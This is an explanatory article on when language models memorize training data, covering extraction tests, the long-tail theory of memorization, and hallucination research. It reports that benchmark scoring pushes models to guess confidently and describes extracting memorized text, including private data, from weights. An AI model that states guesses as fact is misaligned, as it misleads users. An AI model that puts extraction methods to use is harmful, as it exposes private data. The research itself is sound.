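# When language models should memorize their training data and when training should suppress it

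## What it means for a language model to memorize

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and afterwards it can repeat some passages word for word and state many facts from that text. Researchers call this memorization. Developers can influence it through the data they choose, the way they train and the software they put around the model. Suppression means any such change that makes recall less likely. People disagree about how much suppression is desirable. Recall helps a model answer accurately and quote faithfully, but it can also expose private information, infringe copyright and make test results invalid.

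### Tokens, weights and training

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine the probability it gives each possible next token after a given sequence. In an example from Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". A separate rule, called the decoding procedure, then picks a token and adds it to the sequence, and the model repeats the calculation. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle a given prompt yields the same text every time. Many products instead pick at random according to the probabilities, so their answers vary from run to run even though the weights stay fixed.

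Training sets a language model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, the first and larger stage, the model predicts each next token of web pages, books and computer code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Post-training then uses example answers, human preferences or rewards to turn a model that continues documents into one that responds as a chatbot. The two stages can carry different risks because pretraining text is mostly public, while post-training may use prompts that users typed in. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK* that these prompts can contain medical details or a company's unpublished code.

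This procedure favours any regularity that improves prediction, whether that is English grammar or the exact text of one page. The model finds many continuations plausible for most passages, but for a memorized passage one continuation, or a handful of near-identical ones, is far more probable than any other. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a weighted die that lands on three 95% of the time. When they gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", the next token of the first Harry Potter novel had by far the highest probability at each step.

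A model has memorized a training example when its weights contain information about that example beyond what the other examples would let the model predict. Theorists have formalized this comparison for labelled examples. A model that continues 2, 4, 6 with 8 need not have memorized any page containing those numbers, because it could have learned the pattern from other pages. For much-copied text, the "example" has to include all the copies, because a model could still learn the Gettysburg Address from the remaining copies if one were deleted from the training data. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts a text as part of the training data if a near-duplicate of it is there.

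### What the weights hold and what users see

Even the people who build a model generally cannot identify which weights store a given passage, so researchers infer what the model has memorized from its outputs. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) places memorization in the "back end", the trained model, and extraction and regurgitation in the "front end", the model's behaviour under a particular prompt. Extraction means getting a model to output a memorized sequence by prompting it. Regurgitation, as used here, means verbatim recall that the user did not ask for.

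If a model produces a long and distinctive passage of its training text that the prompt did not supply, the passage is in the weights. But the passage may still be there when the model fails to produce it. A different prompt might have worked, or, in a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, a filter may have removed the text before the user saw it. So when a developer reports that a passage no longer appears, the developer may have added an output filter or used unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen content from a finished model's weights. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who obtains them can still try to extract the passage.

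### Wording and facts

Verbatim recall means reproducing training text word for word, or nearly so. Factual recall means stating a fact learned in training, in any wording, without looking it up. *FictionalQA* (2025), which presents a dataset for studying how models acquire knowledge, reports that models very often learn a fact without memorizing verbatim any document that contains it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a model that can recite a sentence stating a fact has also memorized the fact, though only in a low-level form.

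A model can reveal memorized information without repeating the sentence it came from. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a training document states John Smith's phone number in a plain sentence. The model later writes a story in which someone calls John Smith and enters that number. Hardly any of the original wording survives, so a check for copied sentences misses the disclosure.

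Factual recall is also harder to establish than verbatim recall, because a model can answer correctly without having memorized the fact. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a model that has read that A is a student of B and, elsewhere, that B is a professor at university X. The model may correctly infer that A studies at X without having read it anywhere. Such inference is unlikely to explain how a model reproduces a phone number or a page of a novel.

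### Five requests

Most of the disagreements about memorization show up in five things that a user might ask for.

| Request | What a good model should do | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Recite the Gettysburg Address | Recite it exactly | Wording |
| Give the date of a treaty | Give the right date, or admit to not knowing it | A fact |
| Give a private person's phone number | Decline | A fact about a person |
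| Continue a chapter of a novel in copyright | Decline to reproduce it at length; offer a summary or discussion | Wording |
| Answer a published test question | Answer correctly, by working the answer out | What the score measures |

The Gettysburg Address, Lincoln's 1863 speech, is long out of copyright, and a paraphrase is a wrong answer to a request for its text. *Memory Dial* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust how strongly a model memorizes, lists other texts that people may want reproduced exactly, including sacred texts and standardized legal clauses. It also lists drug dosages and historical dates, which seem closer to the treaty example because the number has to be right but the sentence around it can usually change.

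A treaty's date raises no copyright problem, since copyright protects the expression of a fact and not the fact itself. The phone number is a harder case than it looks because, like the date, it is just a few digits attached to a name. Hartmann and colleagues note that emergency service numbers and a company's support address have the same structure as private contact details, yet are meant for public use and worth memorizing. A rule based on the data's format can't separate them, because the difference depends on whose number it is and whom they meant it for.

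For the novel, "wording" has to cover more than an exact match. Lemley and Cooper stress that infringement does not require identical duplication, and Hartmann and colleagues add that a direct translation, or fan fiction that reuses the characters, may also infringe. Still, a model can give a brief plot summary, the characters' names and the year of publication without reproducing the chapter. The first edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's rules for its own models, required them to respect creators' rights and gave song lyrics and the text of a paywalled article as examples, according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The later edition, whose rules thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, keeps that duty and also requires models to protect people's privacy.

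The test question differs from the other examples because nothing is wrong with the output. A student who asks it wants the right answer, wherever it came from. But a researcher who uses the same question to measure ability learns much less if the training data contained the answer, a problem called contamination. Having the model refuse to answer would not repair the measurement, so the problem has to be fixed before or during training, or the researcher has to change the question.

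Roughly, copyright protects wording, privacy protects facts about people, and accuracy depends on recalling facts, and also wording when someone wants a quotation. A method that weakened only verbatim recall would help keep a model from reproducing the novel, but the model could no longer quote the Gettysburg Address reliably, and it would still recall the treaty and the phone number.

### The standard extraction test

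Researchers usually measure verbatim recall by prompting the model with the first 50 tokens of a passage known to be in its training data and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Satvaty and colleagues found that these lengths are the most common. Cooper and colleagues describe this kind of test, which prompts with a prefix and checks for a matching suffix, as the standard metric in research and in the reports that companies publish with new models. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models built for studying memorization, instead uses a 50-token prompt and a 100-token continuation.

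*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the formal definition. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if there is a *k*-token string *p* such that *p* followed by *s* occurs in the training data, and the model produces *s* from *p* under greedy decoding. If the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with the right digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. In practice, *s* has to be longer than a phone number for the result to mean much, because a capable model can guess a short or formulaic continuation. In the data that Carlini and colleagues used, 50 tokens came to about 25 words on average, more than a typical English sentence. Some text is predictable even at that length, so calibrated versions of the test compare the result with similar text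 that was absent from training.

The test also errs in the other direction, because a single changed comma keeps a passage from counting as memorized. Satvaty and colleagues cite work in which accepting close matches as well as exact ones could double the measured amount of memorization. The test applies directly to the Gettysburg Address and the novel, but it barely measures factual recall and would not flag the invented story about John Smith's phone number.

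### What the 2022 measurements found

Carlini and colleagues used this kind of test for the first broad measurement of how memorization varies. They studied the GPT-Neo family, four models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection. Testing all of it would have taken more than 30 years on a single processor, so they drew roughly 500,000 sequences of various lengths, over-representing heavily repeated ones, and prompted each model to produce the last 50 tokens of each sequence.

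The extractable share rose with three things, each time in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the quantity.

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase added 19 percentage points. From the smallest model to the largest, a factor of 48, that slope implies about 32 points.
- **Repetition.** Sequences that occurred only a few times in the training data rarely came out, while those that occurred hundreds of times often did.
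- **Prompt length.** For the largest model the share went from 33% with 50 tokens of prompt to 65% with 450.

To check whether larger models are just better at predicting text, seen or unseen, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model family trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly strings of numbers and common phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models also did no better than smaller ones. These results are fairly convincing evidence that the GPT-Neo models had memorized some of their training data.

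The percentages need careful reading because the sample contained so much repeated text. When the researchers sampled sequences uniformly and asked for the last 50 tokens of 1,000, the largest model succeeded 7% of the time, the smallest 4% and GPT-2 2%. From such figures they concluded that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the largest model but not from GPT-2. The amount reproduced also differed greatly between model families. OPT, trained on an overlapping collection from which its developers had removed duplicates, reproduced less of the Pile at 66 billion weights than GPT-Neo did at 125 million. Larger OPT models still reproduced more than smaller ones, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites several later studies that support the effects of size, repetition and length. The 2022 percentages are best read as a historical record of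 particular small models and one dataset.

### Desirable to whom

Carlini and colleagues treated memorization as a defect, and so did much of the early research, because that research came out of work on privacy. Surveys now distinguish between undesirable and desirable memorization. Satvaty and colleagues list as undesirable the leaking of personal data and passwords, the reproduction of protected works, inflated test scores, and answers based on outdated knowledge. They list as desirable the retention of facts, the learning of vocabulary and grammar, and the chance for outsiders to audit what a model was trained on. An earlier, more detailed table by Hartmann and colleagues lists both benefits and risks for nearly every type of content. Verbatim memorization, for example, allows a model to quote but also to leak sensitive text, and the memorized facts it uses to answer questions can expose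 people. Another survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), reports that factual question answering shows the strongest memorization effect of any task, and that the effect increases with model size. This suggests that the growth of memorization with scale, which looked like a hazard in 2022, is also part of why larger models can answer more factual questions correctly.

The same recall can serve one person and harm another, so the division does not sort stored text into two fixed groups. Satvaty and colleagues say the judgment depends on whether a developer, a user, a copyright holder or the subject of the data is making it, and on the context in which the content appears. A reader who asks for the next page of the novel may be getting for free what the author sells. But the author may type the same request if she suspects that a company trained on her book, and a model that continues the chapter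 gives her evidence that it did. If the company suppresses the output, it protects her sales but also deprives her of that evidence.

The same survey also says that memorization always carries an undesirable risk, even when it is useful. That seems right for the phone number but too strong for the Gettysburg Address, because it is hard to name anyone it would harm if a model memorized the speech.

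## The view that accurate learning requires memorization

Neural networks commonly reproduce the labels of 95% to 100% of their training examples, including some that people labelled wrongly, even when they label only 50% to 80% of new examples correctly. The same algorithms reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after researchers replace all its labels with random ones. These results fit badly with the usual teaching in machine learning courses that memorization is the opposite of generalization, which means doing well on examples that were absent from training. If memorizing wrong labels were pure waste, developers who tune their systems for accuracy on new data should have tuned it away. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) offered the explanation that on data with many rare cases, an algorithm that does not memorize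 will make more mistakes on new examples.

### Useful rare examples and useless outliers

The argument concerns classification, the task of assigning a label such as "bird" to an input such as a photograph. The class "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the photographs, a pattern statisticians call a long tail.

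Many subpopulations will appear exactly once in a training set drawn from such a mixture, and these lone examples are called singletons. Suppose the training set has only one photograph of a kiwi. The other bird photographs give little indication that this round, apparently wingless animal is a bird, so the algorithm can classify the photograph correctly only by memorizing its label. It will then probably classify other kiwis correctly too.

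Whether memorizing the label is useful depends on how common kiwis are. If the training set has *n* photographs and kiwis make up about one in *n* of all photographs, memorizing the label raises accuracy on new data by roughly 1/*n*, and thousands of such gains add up. If kiwis are a thousand times rarer than that, memorizing it barely helps. But the algorithm can't tell from one photograph which case applies. If it skips the useless outliers, it also skips the useful rare examples, so it has to memorize both to come close to the best possible accuracy.

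Feldman describes an extreme case in which half of the data come from *n*/2 subpopulations with frequency 1/*n*, and the other half from about *n*²/2 subpopulations with frequency 1/*n*². A training set of *n* examples will contain about 0.18*n* singletons from the more common subpopulations and 0.5*n* from the rarer ones, so each singleton has roughly a 27% chance of being worth memorizing. An algorithm given the frequencies could ignore the other 73% with almost no loss of accuracy. Without them, an algorithm that gets half of its training set wrong has an error rate more than 13 percentage points above the best achievable.

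The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the best policy is to fit it, even though the algorithm will then also memorize the singleton labels that are wrong. But if a sparrow is mislabelled, the algorithm can infer the right label from hundreds of other sparrows, and memorizing the error can do harm.

### The definition and the bound

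Feldman defined how much an algorithm memorizes the label of one example:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i]

A is the learning algorithm and S is the training set. Example i consists of an input xᵢ, such as a photograph, and its label yᵢ. A produces a model h, which gives xᵢ the label h(xᵢ). Pr is a probability over the randomness in training, such as the random starting weights. If 98% of models label the kiwi correctly after training on the full set, and 10% do so after training on the same set without it, the kiwi's score is 0.88. An ordinary sparrow scores close to zero, because models can learn to label it correctly from the other sparrows. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.5.

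The memorization score, averaged over examples and datasets, almost exactly equals the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. A classifier with 100% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy therefore has an average memorization score of about 0.25.

The main theorem puts a price on failing to fit singletons. In the simplest version each subpopulation is a single point, and the bound is:

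err(π, F, A) ≥ opt(π, F) + τ₁ × E[errn_S(A, 1)]

- **π** is a list of possible frequencies. Each subpopulation gets a frequency at random from this list, rescaled so that they all sum to one.
- **F** is the probability distribution from which the true labels come.
- **err(π, F, A)** is the expected error rate of algorithm A on new examples, and **opt(π, F)** is the lowest expected error rate that any algorithm could achieve with the same amount of data.
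- **errn_S(A, 1)** is the number of singletons in S that the trained model gets wrong. The 1 stands for "appears once", and E is the average over possible datasets.
- **τ₁** is the average cost of each such mistake.

The cost per mistake is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and n is the number of training examples. α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once, so the ratio is an average of α weighted by that chance. The proof assumes that labels carry no information about frequencies. A wrong answer on a singleton then adds τ₁ to the error on average, and all of this is excess error because the best algorithm makes no mistakes on examples it has seen.

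The bound is about fitting the training data. Fitting an example requires memorization when the algorithm could not have predicted its label from the other examples. If the kiwi looked like every other bird, the algorithm could label it correctly with a memorization score near zero.

Real photographs almost never recur exactly, so a second version of the theorem treats subpopulations as groups of similar inputs. This version multiplies the extra error from not memorizing by a factor that measures how far the model's answer on one member of a group carries over to the others.

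### A worked example

Feldman calculated the error added by not memorizing for a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common item has frequency proportional to 1/*i*. Word frequencies in English roughly follow this pattern. With N = 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are singletons.

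An algorithm that got every singleton wrong would have an excess error of 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8%. Feldman gives about 7%, probably because the example has ten classes, so random guessing would still label a tenth of the singletons correctly. That would reduce the error to 90% of 8%, or 7.2%. For two classes, where guessing gets half of the singletons right, Feldman gives 4%.

The best achievable error rate in the ten-class example is about 15%, so an algorithm that doesn't memorize singletons would have an error rate of about 22%. That is a large loss, but the algorithm still learns most of the task. In this theory, memorization is necessary only for accuracy close to the best possible, and a developer might accept a few more points of error for another benefit.

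The loss in accuracy also depends on the shape of the tail. Feldman proved that if the tail consists only of subpopulations with frequencies far below 1/n, ignoring every singleton barely reduces accuracy. So the theorem does not apply to every dataset with rare items.

### The test on image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether real datasets have the kind of tail the theory requires. They used ImageNet and two smaller datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). Applying the definition directly would have required retraining a network repeatedly without each image in turn, which means millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. They instead trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the other datasets, each on a random 70% of the training images. For any image,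 they could then compare the networks trained on it with those trained without it.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of 0.3 or higher. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. As a group, the memorized images therefore contributed more to accuracy than random images did, even though some were mislabelled or highly ambiguous.

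The theory also predicts that many memorized images should each help with one or two similar test images. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images. Of those test images, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs. When they removed the training images in those pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

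Some of this effect comes from how people collected the data. Pairs with an influence above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. But more than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those were similar images from different sets. MNIST yielded only 35 pairs, as the theory would predict, since handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

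This is good evidence that memorized examples are useful, but weaker evidence that an algorithm has to memorize them, because removing an image is not the same as training on it under a limit on memorization. An earlier experiment by Arpit and colleagues seemed to show that memorization is unnecessary, because it reduced a network's ability to fit random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that nearly all of their networks were still memorizing, since they fitted the real training labels almost perfectly but reached a test accuracy of at most 78%. The ability to fit random labels was clearly correlated with test accuracy only for the two methods that fell somewhat short of a perfect fit.

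### When a model must store irrelevant details

A model could memorize a photograph's short label, such as "bird", and keep almost nothing of the photograph itself, so the theorem about labels does not explain how a phone number or a paragraph ends up in the weights. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved a stronger result for some artificial tasks.

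In one of these tasks, each example is a string of *d* bits from a cluster. Each cluster fixes the bits at a small share of the positions, and the other bits are uniformly random. The algorithm has to identify which cluster a new string belongs to. If it has seen only one string from that cluster, it cannot tell which bits are fixed and which are random. So it has to store a large part of that string to recognize the next member, even though most of what it stores is irrelevant to the task.

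The theorem states that any algorithm whose error is within a small constant of the best possible must satisfy I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd). X is the training set of n examples with d bits each, M is the trained model, and P is the true distribution of the data. The conditional mutual information I(X; M | P) is the number of bits that an observer who already knew P would learn about the training set by inspecting the model. Ω(nd) means at least a constant fraction of nd, the size of the entire training set in bits. Since this observer already knows everything useful about the task, anything they learn from the model is incidental detail.

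Brown and colleagues designed another task as an abstraction of language modelling. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string, and a training example consists of the beginning of that string, with some errors, followed by the next bit as the label. A model with near-optimal accuracy has to encode almost everything about many of the singletons, including the errors. In some settings it must even encode examples from subpopulations so rare that they barely affect accuracy, because it cannot distinguish them from useful ones.

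The same researchers acknowledge that a theorem about information does not show that anyone can recover the data. In experiments on synthetic data from the cluster task, however, they recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of the singletons, using only the answers of simple neural networks and logistic regression models.

These results depend on examples being scarce. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) showed in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that the irrelevant information an accurate model must store shrinks as examples accumulate. If the clusters are bell-shaped clouds of points, it falls roughly as d/k, where *k* is the number of examples from a cluster. In the bit-string task from 2020, it falls much faster, roughly as d/4ᵏ, because the algorithm can discard any position on which two examples differ. For the bell-shaped clusters, they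 also proved that more data is the only way to reduce the required memorization without losing accuracy.

### From classifiers to language models

None of these theorems is about a language model reproducing a page of its training data. Feldman and colleagues connect them to language models by noting that such a model is a classifier whose labels are the possible next tokens. Models represent similar contexts as nearby points, so text also looks like a mixture of clusters, many of them rare. The analogy is plausible but is not a proof. The 2020 theorem assumes that subpopulations are independent. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for natural language, though they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it.

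The argument carries over best to isolated facts. If only one page gives the year of an obscure treaty, a model cannot work out the year from other pages and will get it wrong unless it has stored it. But it needs to store only the year, not the wording of the sentence. A model can predict many of the words on a page of a novel tolerably well from its general knowledge of English. Storing the exact wording mostly helps when the same page comes up again, which happens often for the Gettysburg Address and rarely for most pages of most novels. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorizing rare items may also help a model handle new combinations of them. This is another reason to store the items themselves, but it gives little support to storing whole passages.

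The theory also does not fit easily with the extraction tests. Under the theory, memorization is needed mainly for examples that occur once, but Carlini and colleagues found that verbatim recall rises with repetition. This may be partly because a model can hold a good deal of information about a passage without reproducing it exactly. Still, much of the verbatim recall that researchers can observe seems to come from repetition, and a developer can delete extra copies without removing the examples that occur once.

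### Memorization at the point of best learning

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) studied the question directly in language models in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. They trained 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on formal languages, which are artificial languages in which a known grammar generates every string with a known probability. This let them draw as many fresh test strings as they liked and rule out contamination. They trained each model repeatedly on its training strings, found the pass after which it predicted unseen strings best, and checked whether it had memorized any training strings by then.

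The answer depended on which of the three measures of memorization was used. All three use the model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts a string. The last two columns of the table give the share of training strings that count as memorized at the point of best learning.

| Measure | A string counts as memorized when the model's loss on it is | Varied language | Repetitive language |
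|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection-based | below a fixed threshold | None | Nearly all |
| Counterfactual | below that of a model at the same stage of training that never saw the string | Nearly all | A sizable part |
| Contextual | below the lowest that a model without the string ever reaches | Nearly all | A sizable part |

The measures also differed on which strings a model memorizes first. In one experiment, the recollection-based measure flagged the most frequent of three strings first and the rarest last, and the other two measures gave the reverse order. With more training data, memorization rose under the recollection-based measure and fell under the other two. Ghosh and colleagues compare the rise to a person becoming fluent in a language. Fluency makes any given sentence easier to produce, so a measure with a fixed threshold shows more memorization.

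The standard extraction test is a recollection-based measure. The counterfactual and contextual measures come closer to measuring memorization itself, because they subtract what the model could have learned from other strings. Models that learned the language as well as they could had memorized some of their training strings, according to both of these measures.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that language models cannot learn optimally without memorizing. Their experiments support this for models trained in the usual way, but they did not prove it for every possible method. They also count a string as memorized if the model predicts it even slightly better for having seen it, which is a much weaker standard than being able to recite it. When they tried a training method that temporarily drops the strings a model already predicts best, contextual memorization fell while the average loss on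 new strings stayed about the same or improved. So even if some memorization is unavoidable, models may currently memorize more than they need to.

### Why limits fall hardest on rare groups

If memorization matters most for subpopulations with few examples, limiting it should most harm groups that have many such subpopulations. Feldman illustrates this with two groups that each contain 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies. The larger group supplies 50,000 training examples and the smaller one 10,000. With no limit on memorization, the best achievable error rates are about 1.8% for the larger group and 11.3% for the smaller one. Capping every label's memorization score at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points to the larger group's error rate and 3.5 to the smaller group's, which was already higher.

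How much a group loses depends on both its size and how its examples are spread across subpopulations. A group with 50,000 examples spread over 25,000 subpopulations loses about 3.1 points, because more of its examples are one of a kind. Other researchers have observed the same pattern in practice with methods that shrink a model to save memory and with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can change the model.

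Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, argue that much of the research makes this problem worse by failing to distinguish atypical but valid examples from plain errors. A method that suppresses errors may then also discard the atypical examples that fair treatment depends on. They want training methods that separate the two. If Feldman is right, an algorithm cannot do this from a single example alone, but a developer can use outside information, such as human checks of the unusual cases. Feldman also suggests applying looser limits to the groups that would lose most, if the gain in accuracy justifies the added risk to their privacy.

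That risk is hard to avoid, because the examples a model most needs to memorize are often the most sensitive. In the tasks that Brown and colleagues studied, an accurate model has to store unique examples from small subpopulations, including their peculiar details. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on its records and only one patient has had a certain disease. Limiting memorization would help protect that patient's record, but it would also make the model more likely to miss the disease in the next person who has it.

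## The view that models should recall facts and quotations, and the reply that they can look them up

A language model that has not stored a fact can look it up, admit that it does not know it, or guess. The case for more recall starts with the wrong guesses, which researchers call hallucinations when the model states them confidently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that had stored the date could have given it.

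### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern predicts. A model can reliably recall them only if they were in its training data, so its error rate depends on how often people ask about facts that were not. Alan Turing found that the chance that the next item sampled will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern a person whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays were not in the training data, and if the model answers those questions, it will almost always be wrong.

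The theorem holds with at least 99% probability and says:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- **err** is the model's error rate, and **sr** is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer.
- **|E|** is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday.
- **N** is the number of training examples.
- **δ** measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data.

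With 100 million examples and a singleton share of 20%, the second and third terms subtract about 2 percentage points, leaving a floor of 18% for a model with δ near zero. With one million examples, the floor falls to about 8%, so the bound matters mainly for large datasets.

The floor applies to models that have only been pretrained. Pretraining keeps δ small because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text, and people who write about birthdays rarely write that they don't know them. The floor would not apply to a model that declined every unfamiliar question, but such a model would predict text less well. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that answered questions from a fixed list and responded "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate.

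They also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the floor. To do so, it has to remember the facts it has seen, including those it saw only once. If developers suppressed these facts, the model would have to guess at them as well as at the facts it never saw. This argument concerns the same rare items as the long-tail theorem, but here forgetting them leads to false statements instead of misclassified photographs.

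### Why post-training does not stop the guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks don't reward it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". When a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune models for high scores on such benchmarks will tend to produce models that guess.

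Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with a 50% chance of being right loses four points on average by answering. They want the main benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if every leading leaderboard still rewarded guesses.

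Better grading may not be enough if the model has too little memory to store the facts. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study a simplified world in which the model has seen every true fact and may treat everything else as false. They show that when memory is limited, the best strategy under the usual training penalty is to give all the true facts and some falsehoods the same high confidence. This scores better than forgetting a few facts or being unsure of all of them.

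The memory needed per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between the model's scores for true facts and its scores for falsehoods. For a model that accepts every true fact and a fraction ε of falsehoods, this is log₂(1/ε) bits. Accepting 1% of falsehoods takes about 6.6 bits per fact and accepting 0.1% takes about 10, so halving the error rate takes one more bit per fact. A developer can instead raise the confidence required for an answer, but the model will then refuse some questions it could have answered correctly. Guo and Li saw the predicted pattern in small models trained on random strings and in larger models trained further on the identification numbers of real books.

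### How recall grows with model size and topic frequency

If capacity limits how much models recall, larger models should recall more, and should recall common things first. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and whether its title, authors, year and other details were right, and another model judged its relevance.

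For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, an S-shaped curve based only on the number of weights and the number of works on the topic explained 60% of the variation in quality. According to the curve, a model with ten times as many weights does about as well on a topic about 1,600 times rarer. Size helped most with obscure material. The references that the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-weight version.

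The smallest models' references looked more like filled-in templates than errors of memory. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Among the largest models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, averaged 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. According to the fitted curve, a model would need tens of trillions of weights to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic.

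These results are correlational, and the number of published works is only a proxy for how often a topic appears in the training data. One author also co-founded the checking service. The other four compared its verdicts with human ratings and found that it never accepted a fabricated reference as real, though it failed to recognize some real ones. The broad pattern is believable because many earlier studies found that models do worse on rare subjects. It suggests that scaling alone is an inefficient way to teach a model about those subjects.

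### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A model can also give a wrong answer about a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts that models fail to recall from facts they never stored, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original article up to the point where the fact appears, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in two phrasings and in both directions. For example, a model had to say where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

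GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this standard, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they answered without a reasoning step and 11% to 12% when they used one. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Models also did worse when a question reversed the order in the source text, but not when they could pick the answer from a list.

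Part of the gap arises because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. This difference in definitions does not by itself explain why the gap is so much wider for rare facts, or why reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that reasoning models had not recalled directly.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, also found that models with up to 14 billion weights can contain detectable information about a fact that is hard to get them to output. They could often decode the first token of the right answer from a model's intermediate calculations even though the model then output a different one. When they strengthened the right token at the last step, most of the failed answers began correctly in most of the models, but most full answers were still wrong.

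Smith and colleagues blame limited capacity and Calderon and colleagues blame poor access, but both findings can be right. Facts on Wikipedia are fairly prominent, and the largest models seem to have room for nearly all of them. Details of the 32 works on rural school dropout are much rarer. For well-documented facts, then, developers would probably gain more by training models to use what they have stored than by making them memorize more. But small models still lack much of this basic material. In the Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-weight model had not stored 85% of the Wikipedia facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-weight model.

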